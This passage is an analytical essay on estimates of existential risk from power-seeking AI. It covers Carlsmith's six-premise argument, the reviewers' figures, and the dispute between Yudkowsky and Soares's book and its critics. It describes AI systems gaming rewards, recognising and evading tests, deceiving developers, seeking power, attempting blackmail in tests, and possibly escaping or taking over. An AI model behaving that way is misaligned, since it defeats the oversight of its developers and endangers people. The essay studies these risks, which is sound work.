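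| Disempowerment: they permanently take power from nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| Catastrophe: this is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

### Will anyone build them?

For the timelines premise, Carlsmith relies mostly on other people's forecasts. His colleague Ajeya Cotra had compared the computing power of AI systems with the human brain's, and her model gave a probability above 65% of "transformative" AI by 2070. Surveys of experts were less helpful because the answers were inconsistent. In 2017, experts gave a median probability of more than 30% or more than 50%, depending on the wording, that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2066. They gave only 3% or 10% to the "full automation of labor" by the same year, though this is nearly the same event.

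Carlsmith uses "incentive" broadly in the incentives premise. If people want tables and the cheapest wood is flammable, manufacturers have an incentive to make flammable tables, even though buyers would be just as happy with fireproof ones. Similarly, companies might build APS systems because they want planners, because training a general-purpose planner is the cheapest way to automate many jobs, or because planning develops in a sophisticated system without anyone intending it. Carlsmith gives most weight to the first reason, since tasks such as running a company seem to require choosing actions for their consequences.

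His main reason for doubt is that people have a poor record of predicting which abilities a task requires. They have often wrongly inferred that a machine must plan to do something because humans do. Perhaps many specialised systems, none of them a planner, could do most of the work. But specialisation might not remove the danger. Carlsmith imagines replacing a chief executive with one system that proposes plans, another that predicts earnings, a third that predicts whether human judges would find a plan legal and ethical, and a fourth that divides it into tasks. Together they behave like a planner trying to make money for the company, even though none of them has that goal individually.

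### Why alignment difficulty gets only 40%

Carlsmith distinguishes two standards of safety. A fully aligned system would not seek power in unintended ways under any physically possible circumstances, while a practically aligned one would not do so in the circumstances it actually meets. He expects full alignment to be very hard to achieve, but the premise concerns practical alignment. It compares the difficulty of building practically aligned systems with that of building dangerous ones that look attractive, so it can be false even if alignment is difficult, as long as the dangerous systems are difficult to build too.

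One argument for the premise is that developers reward what they can measure, which may differ from what they want. In one experiment, researchers trained an AI system to race a boat by rewarding it for hitting green blocks along the course. It learned to drive in circles, hitting the same blocks repeatedly. Even a perfect measure may produce the wrong goal. If every maze in training has a green arrow at the exit, a system may learn to look for green arrows, and nobody will notice until it is put in a maze with the arrow somewhere else.

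Tests may also fail to reveal the problem. The computer scientist Charles Ofria wanted to stop the digital organisms in his evolution simulation from replicating faster. He measured each mutant in a separate test environment and deleted it if it replicated faster than its parent. The population evolved to recognise the test environment and stop replicating there, so the fast replicators survived. Any APS system would be far more complex than these organisms and could also work out what its testers hoped to see.

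The next step, to power-seeking, depends on the claim that power helps with almost any aim. Carlsmith treats this as an empirical claim about likely systems, not as a theorem. He cites an OpenAI experiment in which AI agents trained to play hide-and-seek learned to seize and lock movable blocks and ramps, although they received no reward for touching them. This is modest evidence, because OpenAI was not trying to discourage such behaviour, whereas the developers of a powerful system would be.

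That difference is one reason Carlsmith stops at 40%. Training hard against any power-seeking that developers can observe might remove most of it. Developers can also limit what a system can do and where they use it. To deceive developers, a system would need aims that extend beyond its training, something to gain from release, and enough skill to escape notice. Companies also have strong reasons to avoid disasters. The 737 MAX crashes cost Boeing about $20 billion directly, and more in cancelled orders.

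*A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) covers similar ground with two claims, that some capable systems will develop misaligned goals and that some of those will seek power. Unlike Carlsmith's premise, neither claim requires safe systems to be *much* harder to build than dangerous ones, so a reader could give each claim 80% and still agree with his 40%.

### From a trillion dollars of damage to losing control

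Carlsmith counts a failure as high-impact if it does more than a trillion dollars of damage, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina. To explain why anyone would release a system that might do this, he imagines that scientists breed chimpanzees much cleverer than people. The chimps design vaccines and win elections for whoever employs them, in return for food and entertainment, but they would take power if they saw a good opportunity. Many people would refuse to use them. But during a pandemic, or with a rival already using them, somebody would give in, and the cautious would come under pressure to follow. Carlsmith gives 65% to high-impact failures because he expects AI developers to vary in caution in the same way. The other 35% allows for three possibilities: smaller failures may already have prompted an adequate response, the systems may be too limited to do so much damage, and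 companies and governments may work hard to prevent it.

Disempowerment goes far beyond damage, and Carlsmith gives it a probability of 40%. He thinks societies may correct their mistakes in time, as some did when they cut back on nuclear power after accidents. But corrections can be superficial. Penalising a system for lying may only teach it to avoid lies that people detect. More capable systems would also make fewer visible mistakes, which could look like progress on safety. And people can ignore clear warnings for a long time. Scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896 and had begun to agree about climate change by the 1980s, but the problem was still getting worse when Carlsmith wrote.

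Nate Soares, who then ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is much more pessimistic in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. He thinks an AI system able to do a trillion dollars of damage will usually be able to kill everyone, so there may be no large but survivable disaster to serve as a warning. He also expects people to waste any warning they get. He calls the coronavirus a ten-trillion-dollar warning about pandemics and predicts that governments still won't stop the research that makes viruses more dangerous.

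Carlsmith replied that he found the virus example fairly compelling, but that the much smaller accidents at Chernobyl and Three Mile Island had provoked a strong reaction. If an AI system killed 50 million people before anyone stopped it, he would expect research bans and even threats of war against countries that broke them. Soares agreed that this might be enough, but thought such a narrow escape very unlikely. Carlsmith was sympathetic to the point about size, and said he was considering linking his probability of disempowerment more closely to trillion-dollar damage, which would raise that probability.

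Carlsmith gives 95% to the final premise and admits he has thought little about it. He counts an event as an existential catastrophe only if it drastically reduces the value of the futures open to civilisation, so the premise is not true by definition. He leaves 5% for the possibility that the AI systems in charge would create a good future anyway.

### How far the 5% moves

Small changes to the probabilities add up. Raising each of the first five by ten percentage points more than doubles the result.

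| Change to Carlsmith's probabilities | Result |
|---|---|
| First five lowered by ten points each | 1.8% |
| No change | 5.1% |
| First two raised to 100% | 9.9% |
| First five raised by ten points each | 12% |
| Alignment difficulty raised to 100% | 13% |

Carlsmith did a similar test with the lowest and highest figures he found plausible and got results from about 1% to about 40%. His central estimate also moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and which considerations he had in mind. In May 2022 he added a note that his estimate was now above 10%, but he left the six original figures unchanged. Many changes to those figures would produce the new estimate, such as raising each one slightly or doubling the one for alignment difficulty to 80%.

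To check whether the number of premises was distorting his answer, Carlsmith also wrote a version with three. He gave 65% to timelines, 35% to alignment difficulty and 20% to a catastrophic loss of control, which multiply to 4.6%. This is slightly lower than his estimate from the longer version, when it should be at least as high, because the three premises are true in any future where all six are. The gap is too small to matter, but the close agreement is only weak evidence that the number of premises didn't distort his answer, because Carlsmith had become used to thinking in terms of the six.

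### Twelve reviewers and a panel of superforecasters

Open Philanthropy asked philosophers, AI researchers and others to review a draft. *Reviews of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* collects twelve of the reviews, with each reviewer's probabilities. An economist also wrote a review but kept it private. Soares gave his main estimate for the three-premise version, so the table uses the rough figures he later chose for all six premises.

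| Reviewer | Timelines | Incentives | Alignment difficulty | High-impact failures | Disempowerment | Catastrophe | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soares | 85% | 100% | 90% | 95% | 95% | 100% | over 77% |
| Kokotajlo | 77% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 98% | 65% |
| Lifland | 65% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 80% | 95% | 30% |
| Levinstein | 75% | 65% | 65% | 80% | 50% | 90% | 12% |
| Nanda | 65% | 50% | 70% | 63% | 64% | 98% | 9% |
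| Tarsney | 55% | 80% | 50% | 40% | 50% | 80% | 3.5% |
| Wallace | 10% | 80% | 30% | 95% | 75% | – | 2% |
| Anonymous software engineer | 90% | 50% | 80% | 10% | 90% | 70% | 2% |
| Aschenbrenner | 25% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 20% | 50% | 0.5% |
| Garfinkel | 30% | 80% | 15% | 50% | 30% | 75% | 0.4% |
| Anonymous computer scientist | over 99% | 50% | – | over 80% | under 1% | under 0.1% | under 0.001% |
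| Thorstad | 75% | 20% | 0.1% | 30% | 0.5% | 98% | 0.00002% |

The median overall estimate is about 3%, close to Carlsmith's, but Soares's estimate is more than three million times Thorstad's. The reviewers were not a random sample of experts, so the median depends heavily on whom Open Philanthropy asked.

Two reviewers, Kokotajlo and Garfinkel, each gave probabilities for the six premises. Kokotajlo's multiply to 44%, about 108 times Garfinkel's 0.4%. Kokotajlo's probability is five times Garfinkel's for alignment difficulty, about three times for disempowerment, and about two and a half times for timelines. They nearly agree on incentives. Garfinkel thought it might be easy in practice to select systems that don't seek power, and was skeptical that AI systems have "objectives" at all. Kokotajlo thought there were many ways useful warnings might not come.

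People can also reach similar totals for opposite reasons. Wallace and the anonymous software engineer both gave about 2%. Wallace thought APS systems unlikely by 2070 but expected serious failures if companies built and released dangerous ones. The engineer was nearly sure that APS systems would be possible but thought that warnings would prevent serious failures. Wallace also suspected that people will have to understand an AI system's goals before they can build an APS system, in which case progress in capability would bring some progress in safety.

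Thorstad estimates the risk at about one in 4.5 million. Most of the gap between his estimate and Carlsmith's comes from his probabilities for alignment difficulty, which is one four-hundredth of Carlsmith's, and disempowerment, which is one eightieth. He wanted a positive case for the claim that AI systems will seek power, and he doubted that any loss of control would be permanent. Both doubts are reasonable, but his estimate is far too low. Even a 1% chance that Thorstad's reasoning is wrong and Carlsmith's is right would contribute 0.05%, more than two thousand times Thorstad's total. His disempowerment figure is also suspect. He gave alignment only a one-in-a-thousand chance of being as hard as Carlsmith fears, so if it did turn out that hard, he would have good reason to trust his other judgements less.

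Most reviewers' overall figures are just the product of the probabilities they gave the premises, so they don't test the method. Kokotajlo's is an exception. His overall estimate of 65% is 21 percentage points above his product, and he shared the worry that multiplying stages gives answers that are too low. Lifland put the chance of any existential catastrophe caused by AI at 35–40%, compared with 30% for the six premises. Both think a good part of the danger lies outside Carlsmith's list, while Carlsmith added only a percentage point or two for other routes.

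Carlsmith (2023), *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, describes a later exercise in which Good Judgment, a forecasting organisation, asked superforecasters (people with top records in forecasting tournaments) to review the 2021 argument and forecast its premises. They separately answered three questions about when artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across the board, will arrive, and one about the chance that out-of-control AGI will cause an existential catastrophe. The direct estimate of catastrophe is an imperfect check on the product of the premises' probabilities. AGI could cause a catastrophe even if one of Carlsmith's premises is false, so the direct estimate should be somewhat higher even for a perfectly consistent forecaster. Superforecasters also earned their records on questions that could be settled soon,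 unlike these.

### What has to go right for humanity to survive

Soares thinks Carlsmith's estimate depends too much on which outcome he broke into stages. If every stage has a probability of about 50%, as in Silver's forecast, six stages give 1.6% and three give 12.5%. Soares noticed that Carlsmith's 5% lies between the two and worried that the method had produced it. But shortening Carlsmith's argument to three premises did not move his estimate towards 12.5%, and several of his probabilities are far from 50%.

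Carlsmith had also restated his argument in positive terms, as a list of ways to avoid catastrophe, and got 95% for survival. Soares replied that this doesn't test the original estimate, because survival needs only one item on that list, so the 95% is just 100% minus the original 5%. He proposed a list on which survival needs every item. To reach 2070 alive, humanity might need at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy technical problem, and a research culture that takes alignment seriously and handles it competently. A cautious person might give these 50%, 75% and 60%, which makes the chance of survival 22.5%. Soares said these were not his own numbers, but an example of how the same method can also produce a high estimate of risk.

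In his reply, Carlsmith said that the result depends mostly on whether humanity needs all three conditions to survive. Suppose survival is certain if all three hold. If humanity has a 10% chance of surviving when at least one fails, its overall chance of survival is 30%. If it has a 50% chance in that case, the overall chance is 61%, and if it has a 94% chance, the overall chance is 95%, which is Carlsmith's own figure. The three conditions don't determine which of these is right. They also can't all be necessary, because if nobody builds dangerous AI before 2070, humanity will reach that year however hard alignment is. Carlsmith put the chance that nobody builds it by then at 35%, and even Soares put it at 15%.

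Carlsmith also argued that some claims have more separate parts than others, however they are written down. The prediction that you will win the lottery and then be struck by lightning while a shark eats you has several unlikely parts, and multiplying their probabilities is the right way to judge it. If one hidden factor drives several stages, a good argument should make that factor a premise. Soares accepted this distinction but thought that survival was the outcome that required many separate things to happen.

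Lifland, a forecaster, made a related point in his review. Players of strategy board games look for "win conditions", positions from which they are very likely to win. He thinks people should similarly ask what a safe position for humanity would look like, and not only whether a particular AI system will cause a disaster. A safe position requires that no developer anywhere releases a dangerous system. If 50 developers each have a 99% chance of never releasing one, and their chances are independent, the chance that none of them does is only about 60%. Someone who pictures one careful company will probably miss this. But the chances may not be independent, and if all the developers use the same reliable safety method, the overall chance could be close to 99%.

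Carlsmith agreed that it is important to reach a state in which nobody releases such systems, and that he could have emphasised this more. But he thought estimating the overall chance of a good future would bring in too many other questions, such as how people might misuse safe AI or what other disasters might happen first. Lifland replied that one can ask which positions are stable enough to avoid catastrophe without asking whether they are ideal.

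Recasting an argument doesn't add evidence about AI, and someone with consistent beliefs gets the same answer from either list. Soares's version changes the answer that an uncertain person tends to reach by giving every stage a middling probability. That is an equally good reason to distrust Carlsmith's 5% and the 22.5%. Lifland's version does more, because it draws attention to how many developers all have to be careful, which is easy to underrate when using Carlsmith's premises.

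### What the years since 2021 have changed

The timelines premise now looks considerably more likely than the 65% Carlsmith gave it. In 2026 AI systems formalised Fermat's Last Theorem and the classification of finite simple groups in under a month each, and OpenAI used AI to settle a famous question about the Navier–Stokes equations. Carlsmith lists scientific research among the tasks that bring power, and 2070 is still more than forty years away. These results are less direct evidence for strategic awareness, since a system can prove theorems without knowing how to gain power over people.

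The incentives premise has gained some support too. Axiom's staff chose to direct a team of agents that could keep a large project going for weeks, which suggests that planning is as useful as Carlsmith expected. Their setup also resembled his imaginary chief executive in that many systems each did part of the work, although people were in charge.

How much this should raise a person's estimate depends on why the estimate was low. If APS systems were certain to be possible by 2070 and everything else stayed the same, the reviewers' figures would change as follows.

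| | Original product | Product with timelines at 100% |
|---|---|---|
| Wallace (first five premises) | 1.7% | 17% |
| Carlsmith | 5.1% | 7.9% |
| Anonymous software engineer | 2.3% | 2.5% |
| Aschenbrenner | 0.5% | 2.1% |
| Garfinkel | 0.4% | 1.4% |

Early arrival probably would change other things, because it leaves less time for safety research. When Carlsmith put alignment difficulty at 40%, he took into account that fifty years is a long time to make progress. Soares likewise said he would give humanity much better odds if AGI came after 2070.

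The mathematical results provide very little evidence about alignment difficulty or the later premises, because Lean checks the proofs and an AI system gains nothing by submitting one that merely looks right. Most work has no such check. Meta's translations of textbooks into Lean are more worrying because other AI systems approved many that people later found to be badly wrong. The AI may have learned to satisfy a measure instead of doing the job. But it may also have been bad at translation, and nobody has suggested that it was seeking power. Better evidence would come from giving capable systems a chance to gain power or avoid correction when they have reason to think that nobody is watching.

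### Finding the disagreement

Carlsmith said he cared less about the number than about making disagreement productive, and the six premises have been useful for that. Every reviewer except Thorstad put the probability of strong incentives to build APS systems at 50% or more, and Carlsmith's estimate would be just under 10% even if he were certain of the premises about timelines and incentives. The larger disagreements are over whether training can produce systems that don't seek power, and whether people will stop the ones that do.

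Carlsmith's premises have not settled how hard it is to control the aims a system learns, or whether governments and companies would cooperate. Readers also disagree about which question matters more. In replies to Soares's comments, one reader thought that views on AI risk differ mainly because people disagree about the first question, and had seen many worrying signs but no decisive argument that control is very hard. Another strongly disagreed, and thought that optimists were more badly wrong about cooperation.

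Soares and Carlsmith discussed the argument at length and agreed on many details, but Soares still put the probability at more than 77% and Carlsmith at about 5%. Carlsmith thought he had put more weight than Soares on the hopeful possibility at almost every stage. He was also less pessimistic about how competently the world would respond, and he suggested turning that difference into specific predictions, such as what the head of an AI company would do on finding that a system had drawn up a plan to kill everyone. Soares expected the company to retrain the system until such plans stopped appearing, and then carry on. Carlsmith expected much greater alarm.

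## "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies" and a five-stage reply

Soares made his more pessimistic case at length in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which he and Eliezer Yudkowsky published in September 2025. They argue that everyone on Earth will die if any group uses anything like current techniques and understanding to build superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds people at almost every mental task. The philosophy blogger Bentham's Bulldog disagrees in *Against If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies*. He lists five ways humanity could escape, multiplies the chances that each one fails, and estimates a 2.6% risk of extinction or permanent disempowerment through misalignment.

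### The book's argument in six claims

Yudkowsky and Soares write in *Resources for Introduction* that the book covers their entire core argument, but readers disagree about how many premises the argument has. *IABIED Book Review* finds four. The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* finds three explicit premises and two implicit ones that the book hardly argues for. The version below has six, because someone who doubts that AI will have goals at all needs a different answer from someone who expects its goals to be good.

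| | Claim | Main support | Does the title need it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Companies can build superintelligence and will do so soon unless someone stops them | Argument from recent progress and profit | No |
| 2 | It will have goals and pursue them | Argument that training for hard tasks rewards persistence | Yes |
| 3 | Current training cannot control those goals, so they will almost certainly be wrong | Argument, plus an analogy with evolution | Yes |
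| 4 | Almost any wrong goals are easier to achieve without people | Argument that people could interfere and use up resources | Yes |
| 5 | A superintelligence could kill everyone | Mostly analogy, such as the Aztecs facing guns | Yes |
| 6 | Nobody will find and fix the problem in time | Argument, plus analogies with space probes and nuclear reactors | Yes |

The book's title is only about what would happen if someone built superintelligence, so it could be true even if no one ever does. Max Harms stresses this in his reply to Bentham's Bulldog. Harms is a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Soares is president. Yudkowsky and Soares think it is hard to predict whether humanity will build superintelligence soon, and they hope for a ban. Their argument also doesn't need AI to improve itself explosively. *Contra Collier on IABIED* points out that the book's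 takeover story deliberately uses AIs that can't improve themselves much.

### The comparison with evolution

Most of the dispute is about whether training can control an AI's goals. Yudkowsky and Soares explain their doubts with a story about two aliens who try to predict what humans will want. Natural selection favours whatever helps genes to spread, so one alien predicts that people will care about spreading their genes. The other correctly predicts that they will care about things that used to go along with spreading genes, such as sweet food and sex. People now eat sucralose, which is sweet but has no calories, and have sex with contraception.

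AI developers mostly use gradient descent, which makes small, repeated adjustments to the numbers inside a system to improve its score. According to *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, on the book's website, natural selection and gradient descent both "blindly adjust inner parameters to produce a required outward behavior", so neither process depends on why the system behaves well.

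Human evolution is only one case, so it can show that this outcome is possible but not that it is nearly certain. Bentham's Bulldog complains that the book mostly uses the analogy in place of a detailed argument and hardly discusses how evolution differs from AI training. The book's own *Resources for Chapter 4* lists that difference among the questions the chapter covers "implicitly", which rather supports his complaint.

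But as Harms points out, the online material also contains an argument that does not mention evolution. If developers train an AI to paint a barn red, it may come to like smooth arm movements, bright colours or approving looks, since any of these preferences could produce the same behaviour in training. *IABIED Book Review* describes an experiment that supports this, and calls its omission from the book unfortunate. In 2022 researchers trained an AI to collect a coin in a video game, always putting the coin at the end of the level. When they put the coin elsewhere, the AI still ran to the end and rarely collected it.

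The experiment also suggests a remedy, which is to vary the coin's position during training. Bentham's Bulldog expects developers to make AI friendly in a similar way, by training it in many different environments. He says developers will be trying to make AI behave well in new situations, whereas evolution was not aimed at preparing humans for contraception. Harms agrees that this helps, but doubts that developers can foresee enough of those situations. He imagines a human mind that is copied into a computer and edits itself until it wants only to do accounting. Almost nothing in an AI's training would teach it how to treat such a being.

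On the book's website, *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies* compares AI developers to natural selection, not to engineers. Some critics prefer the analogy in *Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent*, which compares training to breeding. This analogy is more hopeful because a breeder has a trait in mind and can reject animals that lack it. But breeders select for behaviour they can see, so by the same analogy developers could still end up with an AI that likes bright colours instead of red barns.

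Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, objects to another use of the analogy, the prediction that AI's abilities will suddenly leap ahead as human abilities did. Pope argues that the human leap had causes specific to evolution, in which each generation of animals loses what it learned when it dies. This objection does little to weaken the book's argument, which does not depend on a sudden leap.

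The barn argument and the coin experiment make it quite likely that current methods will sometimes give AI systems unintended goals. The claim in the title depends on something much stronger, that the goals will almost certainly be wrong, and so wrong that they leave no place for people. A system that slightly overvalued green tea, as in Thorstad's example, would have an unintended goal but would not kill anyone.

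### Five ways out

Bentham's Bulldog considers several ways the disaster could be prevented and estimates the chance that each would work if all the earlier ones had failed.

| Way out | Chance that it works | Chance that everything so far has failed |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody ever builds superintelligent agents | 10% | 90% |
| Ordinary training makes them safe enough | 70% | 27% |
| Better alignment methods arrive in time | 70% | 8.1% |
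| A near miss leads people to shut AI down | 60% | 3.2% |
| Superintelligence is unable to defeat humanity | 20% | 2.6% |

The calculation is

0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8 ≈ 2.6%

The 10% covers both a global ban and the possibility that AI agents never work well. He told Harms that he meant never, even in the very distant future. Axiom's work with teams of AI agents makes the second possibility look less likely.

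Bentham's Bulldog mainly uses "ordinary training" to mean reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare an AI's answers, a second model learns to predict which ones they prefer, and developers train the AI to score well with that model. He compares this to feeding a rat when it does one thing and shocking it when it does another. He also notes that current systems seem friendly and have not, in their written reasoning, considered taking over the world.

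If ordinary training fails, Bentham's Bulldog hopes that researchers will read AI systems' internal workings, build lie detectors, set traps where a system could seemingly misbehave unobserved, and use AI to help with the research. If that fails too, he expects an AI to do something dreadful before it is capable of taking over, and thinks people would probably respond with a ban. Finally, the technology needed to kill everyone might not exist, or might require experiments that people would notice. John von Neumann was perhaps the cleverest person who ever lived, but he could not have taken over the world. Bentham's Bulldog originally gave this last obstacle a 30% chance of preventing catastrophe, which made the total risk 2.3%. He lowered the 30% after learning that an advanced model might be able to run on a personal computer instead of needing a data centre.

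He considers even 2.6% appallingly high. He also puts the chance that AI causes extinction or disempowerment in other ways at about 8%, so his total for AI is roughly 11%.

The result depends mostly on the three middle figures. If each is 20 percentage points lower, the calculation becomes

0.9 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.8 ≈ 11%

This is four times as high, though a reader could make all three changes without disagreeing strongly with him about any one stage. When he discusses near misses, he himself puts the chance of a shutdown at "around coinflip odds", not 60%. That change alone would raise the total to 3.2%.

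In a footnote, he imagines someone who finds the details too hard to judge and gives every stage 50%. The total is then 1 in 32, or about 3.1%. He offers this as an example of uncertainty about the steps still leading to a low total. As with Silver's coin tosses, that figure depends only on the number of stages, so it is no evidence that 2.6% is about right.

### Did he condition on enough?

Bentham's Bulldog expected critics to accuse him of the multiple-stage fallacy, and replied that his figures were explicitly conditional on the earlier ways out failing. If Trump had passed Silver's first three stages, he would very likely have passed the rest, but an AI that developers have failed to align might still be unable to kill everyone. He added that people often make the opposite mistake of not multiplying the probabilities an argument depends on.

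Harms accepts that reasoning in stages can work, but thinks Bentham's Bulldog did not fully follow his own conditions. The best example is the overlap between ordinary training and better alignment methods. The reasons for optimism about better methods include steering an AI's drives through reinforcement learning and training it in many environments, but at that stage we are supposed to assume that such training has already failed.

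Harms suggests merging the two stages. The chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.3 × 0.3, or 91%, which sounds much bolder than two separate figures of 70%. If the failure of ordinary training lowered the chance that better methods would work from 70% to 40%, the total risk would double to 5.2%.

Harms also objects to the 60% chance of a shutdown after a near miss. A shutdown requires an AI to do something frightening and people to notice, unite against it, win, and then keep a working technology banned. If each step has an 80% chance, the chance of all five is 33%, which would raise the total risk from 2.6% to 4.4%. But Harms reaches his 33% by multiplying stages too, so it is open to the same suspicion as the 2.6%.

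One commenter on *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk*, the LessWrong version of Harms's reply, objected that if doom requires many things to go wrong, safety requires only one of them to go right. Any one of the five ways out would be enough, but each can have several requirements of its own, as a successful worldwide ban clearly does.

Another commenter, replying to Bentham's Bulldog, thought mistakes in the stage estimates would be correlated. For example, someone too optimistic about training may also be too optimistic about other methods and about warnings. Suppose a reader thinks the three middle figures are equally likely to be right or to be 20 points too high. The average risk is 6.7% if they are all right or all wrong together, and 5.8% if each is right or wrong independently. Doubt about the figures therefore adds more than three percentage points to the risk, and the correlation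 adds about one more.

### A 99% chance of surviving each year

Bentham's Bulldog acknowledges that people he respects give much higher estimates, including about 10% from Toby Ord, 20% from Carl Shulman and a third from Eli Lifland and Scott Alexander. He answers that taking "the outside view on each step" would still give a total close to his. The outside view means relying on general track records or other people's opinions instead of the details of the case.

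Harms thinks this is exactly what someone using stages should not do. To survive superintelligence for a century, humanity must survive it in 2026, then in 2027 given that it survived 2026, and so on. Someone who knows nothing in particular about 2093 might feel that 99% was a reasonable figure for that year. Using it for every year gives a chance of disaster of

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

Harms uses this calculation to show that an unremarkable guess for each stage can produce a dramatic total. He does not believe it reveals the true risk. For the risk over the century to be 10%, the yearly chance of survival would have to average 99.9%, and nobody can tell by instinct whether 99% or 99.9% is right for 2093.

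Bentham's Bulldog's argument has five stages instead of a hundred, so it is much less exposed to this problem. But Harms is right that outside views are more useful for the whole question than for each stage. The estimates Bentham's Bulldog cites, a median of about 5% among AI experts in 2023 and usually below 1% from superforecasters, are of the overall risk. Nobody has a track record of estimating how often governments ban a technology after two rounds of safety research have failed. If he wants to defer to other people, he should adjust his total directly, up or down depending on whom he trusts.

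### Other routes, and a fairer comparison

Harms also thinks the five stages leave out several routes to disaster. Someone might use an obedient superintelligence to commit an atrocity. A single rogue system might hold humanity hostage with a weapon even if nearly all others were safe. People might gradually hand over control because they could not compete with AI. Bentham's Bulldog's separate 8% covers at least deliberate misuse, so this criticism affects his 2.6% more than his overall view.

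Harms includes misuse partly because the book's title would still be true if terrorists used AI to kill everyone. He admits that this comes close to a "motte-and-bailey", in which someone defends a bold claim by retreating to an easier one. Yudkowsky and Soares argue mainly that superintelligence will have the wrong goals, and a catastrophe caused by terrorists would not confirm that. Bentham's Bulldog also left out ways of surviving that he had not thought of. He considered adding a figure for them but decided against it.

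Harms would replace the five stages with two. Humanity might never build superintelligence, perhaps because of a frightening warning, or it might build it and be fine. This makes it easier to see what the 2.6% has to do with the book. A ban is not evidence against a claim about what would happen without one. If nobody ever stopped development, Bentham's Bulldog's figures would imply a risk of

0.3 × 0.3 × 0.8 ≈ 7%

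The claim in the title is also conditional on techniques like today's. If the better alignment methods are different enough to break that condition, they should be left out as well, and the risk is 0.3 × 0.8, or 24%. By his own figures, the claim in the title has a probability between 7% and 24%. This is far below the near certainty of Yudkowsky and Soares, but closer to it than 2.6% is.

### What each side conceded

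Bentham's Bulldog wrote that existing AI models were "nice and friendly". Harms replied by naming several that were not, including Microsoft's chatbot Sydney, xAI's Grok, and a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o that flattered its users. Bentham's Bulldog then told him that the models weren't so much nice as not "agentic", meaning that they did little on their own initiative. This concession is important because good behaviour by systems that rarely pursue goals is weak evidence of how more goal-directed systems would behave.

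Harms made concessions too. He had attacked RLHF specifically, but a commenter called 1a3orn pointed out that Bentham's Bulldog was probably using the term for current alignment methods in general. Harms agreed that his argument had been too narrow and added a note that much of that section might fail. Another commenter defended Harms, saying Bentham's Bulldog had used the term inconsistently. Harms also accepted that Anthropic's model Claude could easily have been confused when it attempted blackmail in tests. After these concessions, the behaviour of current systems supports each side less than that side had claimed.

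They also disagreed about what the book was supposed to prove. Harms thinks a non-expert who finishes a short book as pessimistic as its authors has made a mistake, because their pessimism comes from years of searching for solutions without finding any. A commenter on the LessWrong version replied that readers of a book with this title expect to learn why extinction is almost certain, not just why it might happen. The commenter added that plenty of researchers know of no alignment method that would work but aren't 99% sure of disaster.

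The commenter is right. If the authors' confidence depends on experience they have not described, readers cannot check it and have little reason to share it. Another commenter suggested the section titles of MIRI's *The Problem*, a short statement of the case, as a summary of the authors' reasons, but the titles do not explain why each claim deserves near certainty.

According to Bentham's Bulldog, Yudkowsky answers the worry that his reasoning might contain a mistake with a comparison to rocket design. If an engineer calculates that a rocket will not fly and gets the calculation wrong, correcting it is unlikely to show that the rocket will fly perfectly. This holds for rockets because very few designs work, so it applies to AI only if very few sets of goals are safe for humanity, a claim his critics dispute.

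### Steps that other reviewers dispute

Jakub Kraus, reviewing the book for Lawfare, finds its thesis unproven because it leaves open how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds the first superhuman system. On the second question, Bentham's Bulldog points out that societies that conquered others had armies and the ability to run many experiments, as well as intelligence. Harms replies that AI systems could get these things too, because they can copy themselves, earn money, hire people and operate robots. His reply makes a takeover easier to imagine, but does not show that it would be almost certain to succeed.

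Changing Lanes' *Book Review* disputes the earlier claim that a capable AI must come to want things, arguing that the book never establishes it. The reviewer later added some evidence against this criticism, from a test in which Anthropic asked models to grade transcripts. When told that a negative verdict would lead to punishment for the transcript's author, the models gave positive verdicts about 74% of the time. When told that a positive verdict would lead to punishment, they gave one only 3% of the time. This difference is a modest sign that the models have preferences, but a preference for sparing others from punishment is no sign that an AI will develop goals that endanger people.

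Academic philosophers are also arguing about whether alignment can succeed. In a reply to critics, Cappelen and colleagues respond to a defence of one of their survival stories, in which people manage to give AI human values. They repeat their doubts about this story, including the worry that AI systems will form goals that conflict with people's. *Book Review* agrees with the book's title, except that it would add "probably" before "dies".

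### How the two arguments compare

Yudkowsky and Soares need five claims to all be true. If each is 95% likely given the ones before it, there is a 77% chance that all five are true. To reach 99%, which is Harms's guess at Yudkowsky's confidence if there are no breakthroughs in alignment, the five probabilities must average 99.8%. Bentham's Bulldog needs only one way for humanity to avoid extinction if he just wants to show that it might survive. But to justify a figure as low as 2.6%, he needs at least the three middle estimates to be about right.

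Both arguments are vague about what counts as aligned. Bentham's Bulldog admits that "alignment by default" is blurry, and the line between ordinary training and better methods is even blurrier. Yudkowsky and Soares need to say how different a new method must be before it no longer counts as a current technique. Otherwise, they could dismiss any successful method as a breakthrough that their title never covered.

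The parts of each argument also share causes. In the five-stage version, ordinary training, better methods and a timely shutdown all depend on people noticing what an AI is really trying to do. If an AI can hide its aims, all three may fail together. The book claims that developers can't control an AI's goals and that they won't fix the problem in time. Both claims depend partly on nobody understanding how these systems work inside, so good methods for reading an AI's internal workings would weaken both.

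Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, complain that there is no standard argument for AI doom to respond to. They run Mechanize, an AI company whose critics say its work will destroy the world, so they have an interest in the answer. Their charge of unfalsifiability is partly fair to the book. *Will there be warning shots?*, on the book's website, counts past cases of AI systems lying and trying to escape as warnings, but also suggests that there may be no unmistakable warning while AI is still too weak to be dangerous. If so, a decade without one would barely count against the book. Bentham's Bulldog can also explain away unwelcome evidence, for example by attributing an AI system's blackmail to confusion.

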